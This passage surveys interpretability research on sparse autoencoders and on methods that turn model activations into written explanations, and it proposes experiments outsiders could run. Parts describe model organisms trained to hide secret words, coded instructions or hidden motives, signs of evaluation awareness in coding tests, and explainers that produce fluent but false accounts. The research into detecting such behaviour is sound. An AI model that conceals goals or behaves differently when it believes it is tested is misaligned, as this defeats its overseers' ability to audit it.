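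*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) takes its dictionary, without further training, directly from the matrix that Gemma 3-4B uses to turn its last activation into token scores. At three of the four places tested, probes on 50 of the dictionary's entries did as well as probes on 50 latents of a trained autoencoder. This doesn't make the probing score meaningless, because the matrix holds a lot of what the model has learned. But it does suggest that training an autoencoder may be unnecessary for probing.

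A random direction is a weak baseline for steering. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026), all 15 autoencoders tested on an astronomy model steered it better than a random direction of the same length, but 13 did worse than a difference of means, which takes one subtraction. The autoencoders' reconstruction scores did not predict which two would do better.

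### Finding what nobody has labelled

In most of these tests, the researcher already knew the concept and had labels for it. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this explains the poor results. They think autoencoders may be a weak way to act on known concepts but are especially good at finding unknown ones.

Their main example is a method called HypotheSAEs, which Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, designed for questions such as why some headlines get more clicks than others. It has three steps:

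1. Train an autoencoder on embeddings of the headlines, which are vectors that summarise whole texts.
2. Select the latents that best predict the number of clicks.
3. Show a language model headlines that activate each selected latent and headlines that don't, and have it describe the difference.

A description such as "mentions being surprised or shocked" is then a hypothesis about what attracts readers. Movva and colleagues compared their method with recent ones in which a language model proposes the hypotheses. They report about twice as many statistically significant findings on real data, with a tenth to a hundredth of the computing. The method needs an outcome to predict, such as clicks, but nobody has to label the concepts. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the second step to account for variables the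 researcher already knows about, so that the method doesn't just rediscover them.

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) also didn't use an outcome. Jiang and Sun worked on the project as MATS participants. The team passed texts through Llama-3.3-70B and recorded which of about 65,000 latents were active anywhere in each text.

The autoencoder method compared two collections of text by finding latents that were active in a larger share of one than of the other. The baseline was a language model that read pairs of answers, proposed differences and summarised them. A second language model checked the hypotheses from both methods. The autoencoder's hypotheses described larger differences on average and cost between a half and an eighth as much to produce. For example, the autoencoder method showed that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more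 often than nine other models.

They also looked for properties that occur together unexpectedly. If latents $i$ and $j$ are active in shares $p_i$ and $p_j$ of the texts, and both are active in a share $p_{ij}$, the strength of the connection is

$$\mathrm{NPMI} = \frac{\ln\left(p_{ij}/(p_i\,p_j)\right)}{-\ln p_{ij}},$$

which is 0 for unrelated latents and 1 for latents that only ever appear together. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 texts are in Croatian, 30 contain many emojis and all the Croatian ones are among those 30. Then $p_{ij}$ is 0.01, $p_i p_j$ is 0.0003 and the score is 0.76. When the researchers planted a pattern like this among ordinary texts, the autoencoder's list contained it. A language model that read the texts directly found the planted patterns only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

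The most useful discovery came from the training data of Tulu-3, an open model. Latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts co-occurred with a latent for "hope" in the answers. Many answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The researchers tested the model on new prompts and found that it had learned to use the phrase, even on some programming questions that, like the maths problems, had several parts and a character in them. The language model they used as a baseline had not found this connection.

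These are real discoveries, but the baselines could have been stronger. For the planted patterns, the language model received about 1,000 texts at a time and could name up to ten connections in each batch. The autoencoder produced a long list of pairs, which an ordinary user would have to read through, but Jiang and colleagues knew which pairs to look for. They also mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash because of its low cost, so a stronger model might have found more.

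The same difficulty arises in auditing games, such as the search for a model's hidden goal that Google DeepMind's team admires. Autoencoders helped investigators find that goal, but so did text search, so the success is weaker evidence for autoencoders in particular. The usefulness of text search also suggests that looking inside a model helps with fewer tasks than it first appears.

### A fair test against a reader

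An outside contributor could test the claim about discovery with planted differences that the person running the methods doesn't know about. A helper would take 2,000 answers from an open model, split them into two sets of 1,000 and choose five properties, such as ending with a proverb or giving prices in an unusual currency. A language model would rewrite between 2% and 20% of the answers in the first set to add each property. It should also rewrite the same number of answers in the second set without adding anything. Otherwise, a method could succeed by detecting the rewriting. Repeating this 20 times with new answers and new properties would give 100 planted differences.

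Each method would then submit its ten best guesses about how the two sets differ:

- **The autoencoder:** an open model reads the answers, and a language model describes the latents whose frequencies differ most.
- **The reader:** the same language model reads the answers in batches, proposes differences and merges them, for the same total cost.
- **The reader with ten times the budget:** this shows whether a failure at equal cost comes from the price or from the method.
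- **Two cheap controls:** word counts, and an autoencoder with random weights whose latents get descriptions in the same way.

A third person, who doesn't know which method made which guess, would decide whether it matches a planted property.

Ranking the autoencoder's latents by the raw difference in how often they are active in the two sets can hide a rare property. If each of 16,384 latents were active in 10% of answers, the standard error of that difference would be 1.3 percentage points, and the largest difference by chance alone would be about 5 points. A property planted in 2% of answers can't produce a difference that large. Dividing each difference by its standard error largely solves this problem. A latent active in 20 answers in one set and none in the other then scores about 4.5, slightly above the highest score expected by chance among so many latents, which is about 4.

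If we treat the 100 differences as independent, the standard error of the gap between two methods' success rates is at most 7 percentage points, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce a 15-point gap. The open model would have to process about 20 million tokens, which should take no more than an hour or two on one H100.

If the reader found as many differences as the autoencoder at equal cost, including the rare ones, there would be little reason to use an autoencoder for this task. If it caught up only with the larger budget, the autoencoder's advantage would be its lower cost, which could disappear as language models get cheaper. The strongest result for autoencoders would be rare differences that the autoencoder found but the word counts, the random autoencoder, and even the reader with ten times the budget all missed.

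## Are sparse autoencoder features real parts of the model?

An autoencoder can reveal a real pattern in a collection of texts even if its latents match nothing in the model that processed them. Explaining the model itself requires latents that match something in it.

People who call a latent real may mean that it has a readable label, that it recurs across repeated training runs, or that the model computes with it. A readable label is the easiest to get. Researchers usually score a label by asking a language model to use it to predict which texts activate the latent. A high score shows that the label describes those texts well, but researchers need separate experiments to test whether the latent recurs or the model uses it.

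### What recurs when only the seed changes

An autoencoder's weights start as random numbers generated from a value called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, a small open-weight model, changing only the seed. Each had 32,768 latents and processed the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

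The order of the latents is arbitrary, so the researchers paired them up using the Hungarian algorithm, which matches two lists one to one to maximize average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder's directions, which determine when a latent is active, and once on the decoder's, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. A latent counted as shared if it got the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents met these criteria, and 30% did in an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B.

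Training more dictionaries only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these latents had good labels. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1, but the latent paired with it in another dictionary pointed in a nearly unrelated direction.

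*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with 96 seeds on layer 7 of GPT-2, using 16,384 latents. For each latent in one dictionary, it counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a decoder direction whose cosine similarity to that latent's direction was at least 0.7. The results depended on how the autoencoder limits the number of active latents.

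| Design | Explained variance | Latents that recur in at least 95% of runs | Latents that recur in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the sum of the latents | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| Keep the 64 largest latents | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| Keep the 80 largest latents | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |
| Learned threshold for each latent (JumpReLU) | 0.902 | 60% | 4% |

These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the dictionaries were smaller and the encoder directions did not have to match. Longer training helped only up to a point. In the design that keeps 64 latents, the share of latents that almost never recurred levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

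The latents that recur also matter more. Deleting them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable latents, which were active a little less than half as often. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the labels could still score well, but few latents recurred. Repeating the training can therefore reveal a failure that isn't visible in the label scores.

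Latents can also fail to recur because a dictionary was trained on too little data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million activations. In one design, a dictionary trained on 5 million activations shared only 2% of its latents with the reference, and one trained on 50 million shared 29%, although reconstruction was already close to the reference's. In another design, a latent for medical topics was paired with one that responded to mathematical expressions and code.

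These comparisons varied the amount of data, not the seed. In two of the three pairs of latents that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the two latents have the same position in their respective dictionaries. With more than 16,000 latents, this would be extremely unlikely unless both dictionaries started from the same random weights. If they did, the overlap would probably be even lower with a new seed.

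### Properties without a single direction

Some latents may fail to recur because the property they describe has no single direction. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites several other studies as strong evidence that models encode some concepts non-linearly.

Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, and all times are equally common. Three directions 120 degrees apart can express every point on the circle, using at most two at a time. Rotating all three by 60 degrees works just as well, so a second run may learn the rotated set. Each direction is 60 degrees from the nearest direction in the other set, which is a cosine of 0.5, so all three would count as unshared even though both dictionaries describe the same circle.

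With eight evenly spaced directions, each one's nearest counterpart is at most 22.5 degrees away, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.92. All eight would now count as shared, even though no eight times of day are special in the model. Matching latents one by one can therefore miss a real structure or make arbitrary pieces of one look real.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial activations with 32 entries. They gave each of 80 features its own direction and placed another 20 in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but latents for the other 20 recurred in only about a quarter of runs. In GPT-2, the unstable latents from one run lay in much the same region as those from another.

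But that region is far larger than a plane. Its effective size is roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (59% to 65%), and a random region of that size would already contain about 60% of a typical vector's squared length. The runs also overlapped in smaller regions built from only the most important directions. This is better evidence, but it doesn't show that each unstable latent is a piece of some curve or surface.

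A dictionary could use small groups of directions instead of single ones, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops such a method. Researchers could also search for curved structures directly, but a search that is too flexible will find anything. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, some non-linear map can match any network to any algorithm. In their experiments, such maps perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for a grammatical task that those models cannot do. A curved explanation therefore needs a limit on the complexity of the map, and nobody has a principled way to set that limit.

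### When only one dictionary fits

Mathematicians call a dictionary identifiable if the data allow only one best solution, apart from the order of its entries. Repeated training could in principle find a model's features if they are identifiable, but if they aren't, a better training method won't make the dictionaries from different runs agree.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that as a dataset grows, a dictionary trained on a fixed fraction of it approaches the one trained on all of it. But the proof assumes that the features are identifiable and that training finds the best solution, so it can't show that either is true of a real model. It is more useful as a test of those assumptions, because at least one must be false if dictionaries still differ however much data they are trained on. Paulo and Belrose attribute these differences to training, because the loss has many local optima and a run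 can end in any of them.

Other proofs derive identifiability from assumptions about the data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes a result by Cui and colleagues, who show that autoencoders recover extremely sparse features if no two feature directions are less than 90 degrees apart. A space with $d$ dimensions can hold at most $2d$ such directions, or 4,608 in Gemma-2-2B, so this condition leaves little room for superposition.

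Weaker conditions allow some overlap between directions. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), little is known about whether the dictionaries that autoencoders learn meet these conditions. The usual encoder may also be too simple to compute the solutions that the theory covers.

### How "short" loses its first letter

Even a latent that recurs in every run may misrepresent the model, because every run trains the autoencoder to keep few latents active. This objective can produce misleading latents when one property always implies another.

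A larger dictionary often divides a general latent into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B with one latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with an uppercase "L". Splitting like this does little harm, since anyone who finds both latents can combine them.

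Feature absorption is harder to notice. The same researchers found a latent that appeared to detect words starting with "s" but was inactive on "short". A second latent, specific to "short", was active instead.

This happens because of the training loss. Let $f_S$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_{\text{short}}$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The activation for the word is $f_S + f_{\text{short}}$. If each property has its own latent, both latents have the value 1, so the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$.

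The autoencoder can instead move a share $\delta$ of the "starts with S" direction into the "short" latent and reduce the general latent to $1-\delta$. The decoder's columns have length 1, so the "short" latent must grow to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to compensate. The reconstruction stays perfect, and the penalty becomes

$$\lambda\left[(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right].$$

This falls steadily from $2\lambda$ at $\delta=0$ to $1.41\lambda$ at $\delta=1$, where the general latent is completely off. The loss on other words with "s" is unchanged, because the "short" latent is inactive on them. Chanin and colleagues leave out the rule about length in their proof and find a larger reduction, but reach the same conclusion. In an autoencoder that keeps only the $k$ largest latents, absorption frees one of the $k$ places for another latent.

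The calculation compares only one family of solutions, so it doesn't prove that training must end in absorption. But an autoencoder trained on four artificial features did learn the absorbed solution when one feature always implied another, and it recovered all four when the features were independent.

In Gemma-2-2B, switching off the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent, switching it off had little effect. The model was therefore still using that direction for the word "short", even though the "starts with S" latent was inactive.

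Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Absorption is easy to detect with first letters because anyone can check which words start with "s". It is harder to detect in a latent for deception, which might be inactive on one kind of deception, because nobody has a complete list of examples to check it against.

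### Nested dictionaries and tests with known answers

The best-known attempt at a repair is *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), whose name comes from the Russian nesting dolls. Training requires the first few latents to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. The reconstruction errors of all the groups are added together:

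$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert h - \hat h_m\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\hat h_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents. If "starts with S" is in the smallest group and "short" is not, the smallest group has to represent the first letter of "short" without help. Absorption would then increase its error. The nesting gives no such protection when both latents belong to the same groups.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that these dictionaries showed much less absorption and splitting than other designs on Gemma-2-2B. But the method doesn't guarantee that the same latents recur across runs.

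Artificial data makes it easier to test whether a design finds the true features, because those features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 features, about 34 of which are active at a time. Some features occur together, and 10,880 of the 16,384 are arranged in hierarchies, where a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is. Nested dictionaries recovered the features best despite reconstructing the activations poorly, but no design recovered them perfectly.

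Korznikov and colleagues ran the same benchmark and got a different ranking. The design that keeps the $k$ largest latents did best, with an average similarity of up to 0.83 between true and learned directions, and nested dictionaries did worst, with 0.31 to 0.38. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not included the top-ranked design, but that doesn't explain why nested dictionaries came last. The two groups also used different training settings, and only one group's score lets several features match the same latent.

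An outsider could settle this by training three designs under both groups' settings, with five seeds each, and computing both scores for all 30 dictionaries. At the benchmark's recommended size, one dictionary takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100, so the whole comparison would take at most ten hours.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a design that fails on their benchmark is unlikely to work on a real model, because every artificial feature has its own direction, as autoencoders assume. This is a good reason to worry about a failure, but real activations could be easier in other ways. The researchers estimate that directions in the benchmark overlap as much as those of a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. A model with fewer features would have less overlap.

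Success on the benchmark is weaker evidence than failure. The benchmark contains no circles, so a design could recover every artificial feature and still cut a circle into arbitrary pieces. The scores that researchers use on real models also need checking. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests them on artificial data by comparing trained autoencoders with a perfect one, built from the true features, and with deliberately broken ones. A score is a poor guide if it doesn't rank the perfect autoencoder above the broken ones.

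### Whether the model computes with a latent

A proof about an autoencoder's accuracy may not settle whether its latents are part of the model. In September 2026, Ladner and Althoff published *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, which gives what they believe are the first formal guarantees of this kind for language models. They calculate an upper limit on the reconstruction error at one layer. The limit covers a region around the activations that different wordings of a sentence produce, including untested points.

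The guarantee concerns only the reconstruction. The two rotated dictionaries for the time of day would have the same error, so a small limit on that error doesn't show which one matches the model, if either does. The researchers also build the region separately for each layer because their method can't yet follow it through the whole model.

Their rewording experiments are more relevant to individual latents. When one word was replaced with a synonym, an average of roughly 11 of the 20 most active latents stayed the same in GPT-2, and 17 or 18 did in Gemma-2-2B. These changes seem to count against the latents, but some may have occurred because the model's computation changed, since its next-token prediction also changed for 21% of such rewordings.

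Interventions such as deletion are a more direct test of what the model uses, but they can also mislead. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied their reliability for circuits in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* Researchers score a circuit by replacing the signals from everything outside it and measuring how well the model's output is preserved. In 13% to 24% of comparisons between equal-sized circuits found by four automatic methods, the circuit with the better score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts.

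One cause is that replacing signals puts the circuit in conditions that never occur in the intact model. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 selected errors. The study, from October 2026, did not test autoencoder latents, and its measure of which circuit is better also relies on replaced signals. But deleting a latent changes the input to every later layer in a similar way, so a single deletion experiment is weak evidence that the model uses that latent.

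### Finding out whether a latent is an artefact

A contributor could train ten dictionaries on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different seed, on the same billion activations. If training time grows in proportion to the number of latents and activations, then at the benchmark's speed each dictionary would take five to seven hours on one H100, and all ten would take two to three days. If a latent recurs in none of the other nine dictionaries, its true recurrence rate is below about 28%, with 95% confidence. Nine comparisons are enough to pick out latents worth studying further, but too few to distinguish a recurrence rate of 5% from one of 20%.

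For each of these latents, the contributor would subtract its contribution from the activation and measure how much GPT-2's predictions change on texts where the latent is active. They would then do the same with the most similar latent from each of the other dictionaries, scaled to the same length. If the original latent has a clearly larger effect than the similar latents, the model may use its direction even though training rarely finds it. If the effects are the same size, the choice of the original direction is an artefact of the seed, though the region the latents share may still be a real part of the model. If none of the latents has a larger effect than a random direction, these texts provide no evidence that the model uses the region.

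Absorption needs a different test, because its errors may recur with every seed. Google DeepMind has published autoencoders for each layer of Gemma-2-2B in several sizes and levels of sparsity, and the model fits on a consumer GPU. A contributor could choose an early layer, list the words starting with "s" that a linear probe detects but the "starts with S" latent does not fire on, and repeat this for each autoencoder at that layer. They would also remove the probe's direction from the model's activations on each listed word, to confirm that the model depends on it to name the first letter.

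If the missed words change from one autoencoder to the next but the model still uses the same direction for all of them, the gaps are artefacts of the autoencoders. If the same words are missing every time, the result is harder to interpret, because every autoencoder in the collection started from the same seed, as Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team. The contributor would have to train a few more with new seeds and different sparsity penalties before concluding that the model itself treats those words differently.

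## Do written explanations of activations report what is in them?

The latents of a sparse autoencoder have no names, so somebody has to study examples and label each one. Since 2024, researchers have tried to avoid this step by training a language model to take an activation as input and describe it in plain English. But a language model can write a plausible description without using the activation, so plausibility is weak evidence that the description's content came from the activation.

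### Putting an activation into a prompt

These methods use two models. The target model is the one being studied, and the explainer, usually a modified copy of the target, writes the description.

1. The target model reads a text, and the researcher saves its activations at one layer.
2. The researcher writes a prompt for the explainer, with one placeholder token for each saved activation.
3. While the explainer processes the prompt, the researcher inserts the saved activations at the placeholders.
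4. The explainer answers in words.

An early version, Patchscopes, used the explainer without any extra training. In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which trains the explainer on questions with known answers. They generated conversations in which the assistant had instructions to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate. The explainer received activations from part of a conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" For a question $q$, activations $v_1,\dots,v_K$ and a correct answer with tokens $a_1,\dots,a_T$, training of this kind minimises

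$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(a_t \mid q, v_1,\dots,v_K, a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

This rewards the explainer for giving the right answer, however it arrives at it.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained explainers on more varied tasks. They kept the LatentQA questions and added seven sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. In a third task, the explainer receives the activations of up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to write the tokens that came just before or after them. At each placeholder, they add the saved activation $v_i$ to the explainer's own activation $h_i$:

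$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

The explainer therefore learns the direction of $v_i$ but not its length.

The main tests used model organisms that conceal information. In one set, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B each give hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the game Taboo. Another set learned during training whether the user is a man or a woman, but denies having this information. A third follows coded instructions in its prompt without revealing them. The explainers had not been trained on activations from such models.

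The Activation Oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. Always guessing the same one of the 20 words would be right about 5% of the time, so the oracle can't have been just repeating one word. On the coded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. The oracle also did at least as well as the best text-based methods on two of the three secrets. The strongest text-based method was simply to have the model continue a user message that began with words such as "The secret is".

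The oracle often makes wrong guesses, and because it was not trained to express doubt, they are worded as confidently as its correct answers. Karvonen and colleagues also found that simple prompting worked well for detecting hallucinations, so an explainer may add little on that task.

### Explanations trained by reconstruction

An Activation Oracle needs someone to ask the right question. If researchers already know what to look for and have labelled examples, a linear probe is simpler. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that needs neither questions nor labels.

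A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts. A verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$, and a reconstructor, built from the target model's earlier layers, turns that text back into an activation $\hat h(z)$. The verbalizer samples several texts for each activation, and reinforcement learning makes texts with a higher reward more likely. The reward is

$$r(h,z) = -\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert_2^2.$$

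At the same time, the reconstructor learns to map the texts to the original activations. The reward doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. When the researchers started from unmodified copies of the target model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so they first trained both parts on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. The explained variance was about 0.3 to 0.4 after this warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

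One of the best results came from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the explanations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and later found examples where the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language.

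They also checked explanations by intervention. When Claude was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the explanation, changed related words to match, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation changed the rhyme about half the time. In a second experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but Claude gave even ones because its prompt said they would be rewarded. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation produced a vector that led to more odd numbers than a random vector did. The second result is stronger evidence than the first because the edit did not contain the answer.

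Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI agent using these autoencoders found the hidden motive of a model organism in 12% to 15% of attempts, without access to the data that created the motive. Agents with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. The explanations also contained signs of evaluation awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, but in less than 1% of real conversations.

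The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic described in July 2026, also turns activations into words, but without a second model writing sentences. It is named after the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that shows how small changes in one vector affect another. The lens picks out a small, changing set of words for concepts the model is using but has not written. The researchers call this set the J-space. For example, once "France" is active there, Claude can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

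A list of words leaves less room for invented detail than a paragraph, but the reader has to work out how the words are connected. *J-Space*, an explanatory article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

### The same score without the activations

Suppose a text mentions the United States and the question asks for its currency. The explainer only has to work out from the activation that the text is about the United States. It can then supply "dollar" from its own knowledge, so its answer doesn't show whether the target model had computed the currency.

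In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this with questions about currencies, foods, athletes, companies and constellations. They compared explainers against the same language model given only the text and the question. The table shows the average share of correct answers across six tasks.

| Model | Explainer trained on LatentQA | Untrained explainer (Patchscopes) | Text only |
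|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The trained explainer never saw the text, so it must have used the activations to identify the subject, but it may not have used anything else in them. Li and colleagues showed that this was possible by training another model to rebuild the text from the activations. They gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary Llama, which again averaged about 0.64. These tasks therefore can't show whether an explainer reports anything beyond the input.

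*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the same problem, which researchers call text inversion. The oracles' third training task, writing the tokens that came before an activation, may make the problem worse because it is itself a form of text inversion. The paper proposes using activations from several layers and positions, along with a better set of questions, but describes a better version of that task as the likely source of the largest gains.

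A stricter test uses facts that only the target model was trained on. Li and colleagues trained models on biographies of imaginary people, then asked an explainer about each person using activations from a different text about them. In the first version, a person's nationality and tastes could be guessed from their name, and the LatentQA explainer gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts to remove this link, it was right 3% of the time. Its answers matched the original facts more often than the shuffled ones, which suggests that it was inferring them from the names. With invented names and invented answers, it scored zero.

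A low score doesn't always mean that the explainer ignored the activations, because they may not have contained the fact. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled test and gave the target model only a sentence with the person's name. Their oracles answered 35% of questions correctly on Claude Haiku 3.5 and about 14% on open models, where an untrained explainer answered 5%. The target models answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so they may not have stored the facts in a form that is easy to read.

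Li and colleagues also reversed the test by training the explainer, but not the target model, on the invented facts. An explainer that reported only what was in the activations should have scored zero, but the LatentQA explainer scored between 12% and 45%. Some of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers and an explainer that had learned the list would be right at least 10% of the time by picking one at random. Either way, the answers came from the explainer's own knowledge rather than from the activations.

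This matters for Anthropic's auditing result because the researchers built the verbalizer from the model organism, so its weights contained traces of the documents that had taught the organism its motive. An auditor might not mind, since the motive is real either way. But to test whether the activations revealed the motive, someone would have to run the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5. If the verbalizer still described the hidden motive, it would be drawing on its own weights.

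The results on evaluation awareness need a text-only comparison too. Some explanations mentioned SWE-bench by name, but a model that read only the problem might also recognise its source. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that signs of awareness became less frequent when they made the tests more realistic or steered against awareness. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that both changes would have the same effect if the activation represented an artificial prompt or a benchmark's format. Those experiments therefore don't establish that the model believed it was being tested.

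### A good reconstruction from false claims

Reconstruction rewards a text for distinguishing one activation from others. If a verbalizer always wrote "bread" for passages about dogs and "cake" for passages about cats, the reconstructor could learn this code and recover the activations well.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a MATS project, used Anthropic's code to train NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B and changed only the warm start. One run added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to each of Claude's descriptions. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps, because a sentence that appears in every description can't help tell activations apart.

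In another run, Claude wrote deliberately false descriptions. The table shows the explained variance and the share of claims that another Claude model judged true of the text, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Descriptions used for the warm start | Explained variance | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

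The two NLAs had nearly the same final reconstruction score, although almost every claim from the second was false. One reason is that Claude usually quoted the final word correctly even when told to lie. When the researchers trained another NLA on only the last paragraph of each ordinary description, which covers that final word, it still scored 0.67. Most of the score may therefore depend on a small part of the explanation.

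This was a small model with a fifth of the usual training documents, and Anthropic's NLAs are more accurate. According to the same post, the text supported 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes, 28% about named entities and 24% about details. The judges differed, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 7.6%. But the Opus NLA had a lower explained variance, 0.61, so a better reconstruction score doesn't mean more accurate explanations.

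*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the two abilities separately. In each of 40 conversations, a model scored the true account of an activation against eight alternatives. When the alternatives described other activations, the true account won all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent versions of the same account with one, two or four claims made false, it won only 56% to 64% of comparisons, where chance is 50%.

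It is unclear whether more training helps. The rate of false claims stayed about level during training in Anthropic's tests but rose in the MATS run. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that explanations became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. Chen proposes a different reward, based on the whole range of activations that an explanation could describe. On three families of open models, this reward limited the growth of unsupported details while preserving the gain in usefulness. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that every ability tested improved early in training but that long training could harm some, so the last version of an NLA may not be the best one for an audit.

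Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust themes more than details, and to give more weight to claims that recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens, because recurring claims were more often true. They could show this only for claims about the text. Nobody can check claims about the model's reasoning in the same way, so the advice may not hold for those claims.

### What is public, and what it costs

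Outsiders can get nearly everything they need to study this question in open models. Karvonen and colleagues have released their code and trained oracles, one of which reads activations from Gemma-2-9B. The Taboo models, which are among the public secret-keeping models Google DeepMind recommends for practice, are built on Gemma-2-9B.

Anthropic has released training code for NLAs, several trained NLAs and an online demonstration. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Natural Language Autoencoders* says the trained NLAs cover Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. The Taboo games used a different model.

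*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports that its researchers could not reproduce LatentQA from the published code and weights. They left it out of their comparison because a faulty version would have made their own method look better. Li and colleagues did train explainers with the LatentQA method and have published their code, which may be a better starting point.

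Training an Activation Oracle for Qwen3-8B took 10 GPU-hours on an H100. For Llama 3.3 70B, it took 90 hours on H200s, a later card with more memory. Training an NLA takes more compute because reinforcement learning has to train two language models and sample many explanations. Even for a 7-billion-parameter model, training all the weights of both models would take several H100s, so an outsider might train small add-ons instead.

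### A secret word and a misleading hint

A contributor could test the public oracle on the 20 Taboo models without training anything. Each model has a secret word, which might be "gold" or "moon". The contributor would first ask each model for its word and save the activations just before it replies, when the text contains no clue to the word.

Two comparisons show where any correct answers come from. In one, ordinary Gemma gets the same prompt as text and has to guess the secret word. In the other, the oracle gets activations from ordinary Gemma, which has no secret word. If the oracle outputs "gold" as often for ordinary Gemma as for the gold model, the word is a common guess. If it outputs "gold" mainly for the gold model and "moon" mainly for the moon model, it is using information from the activations that isn't in the text.

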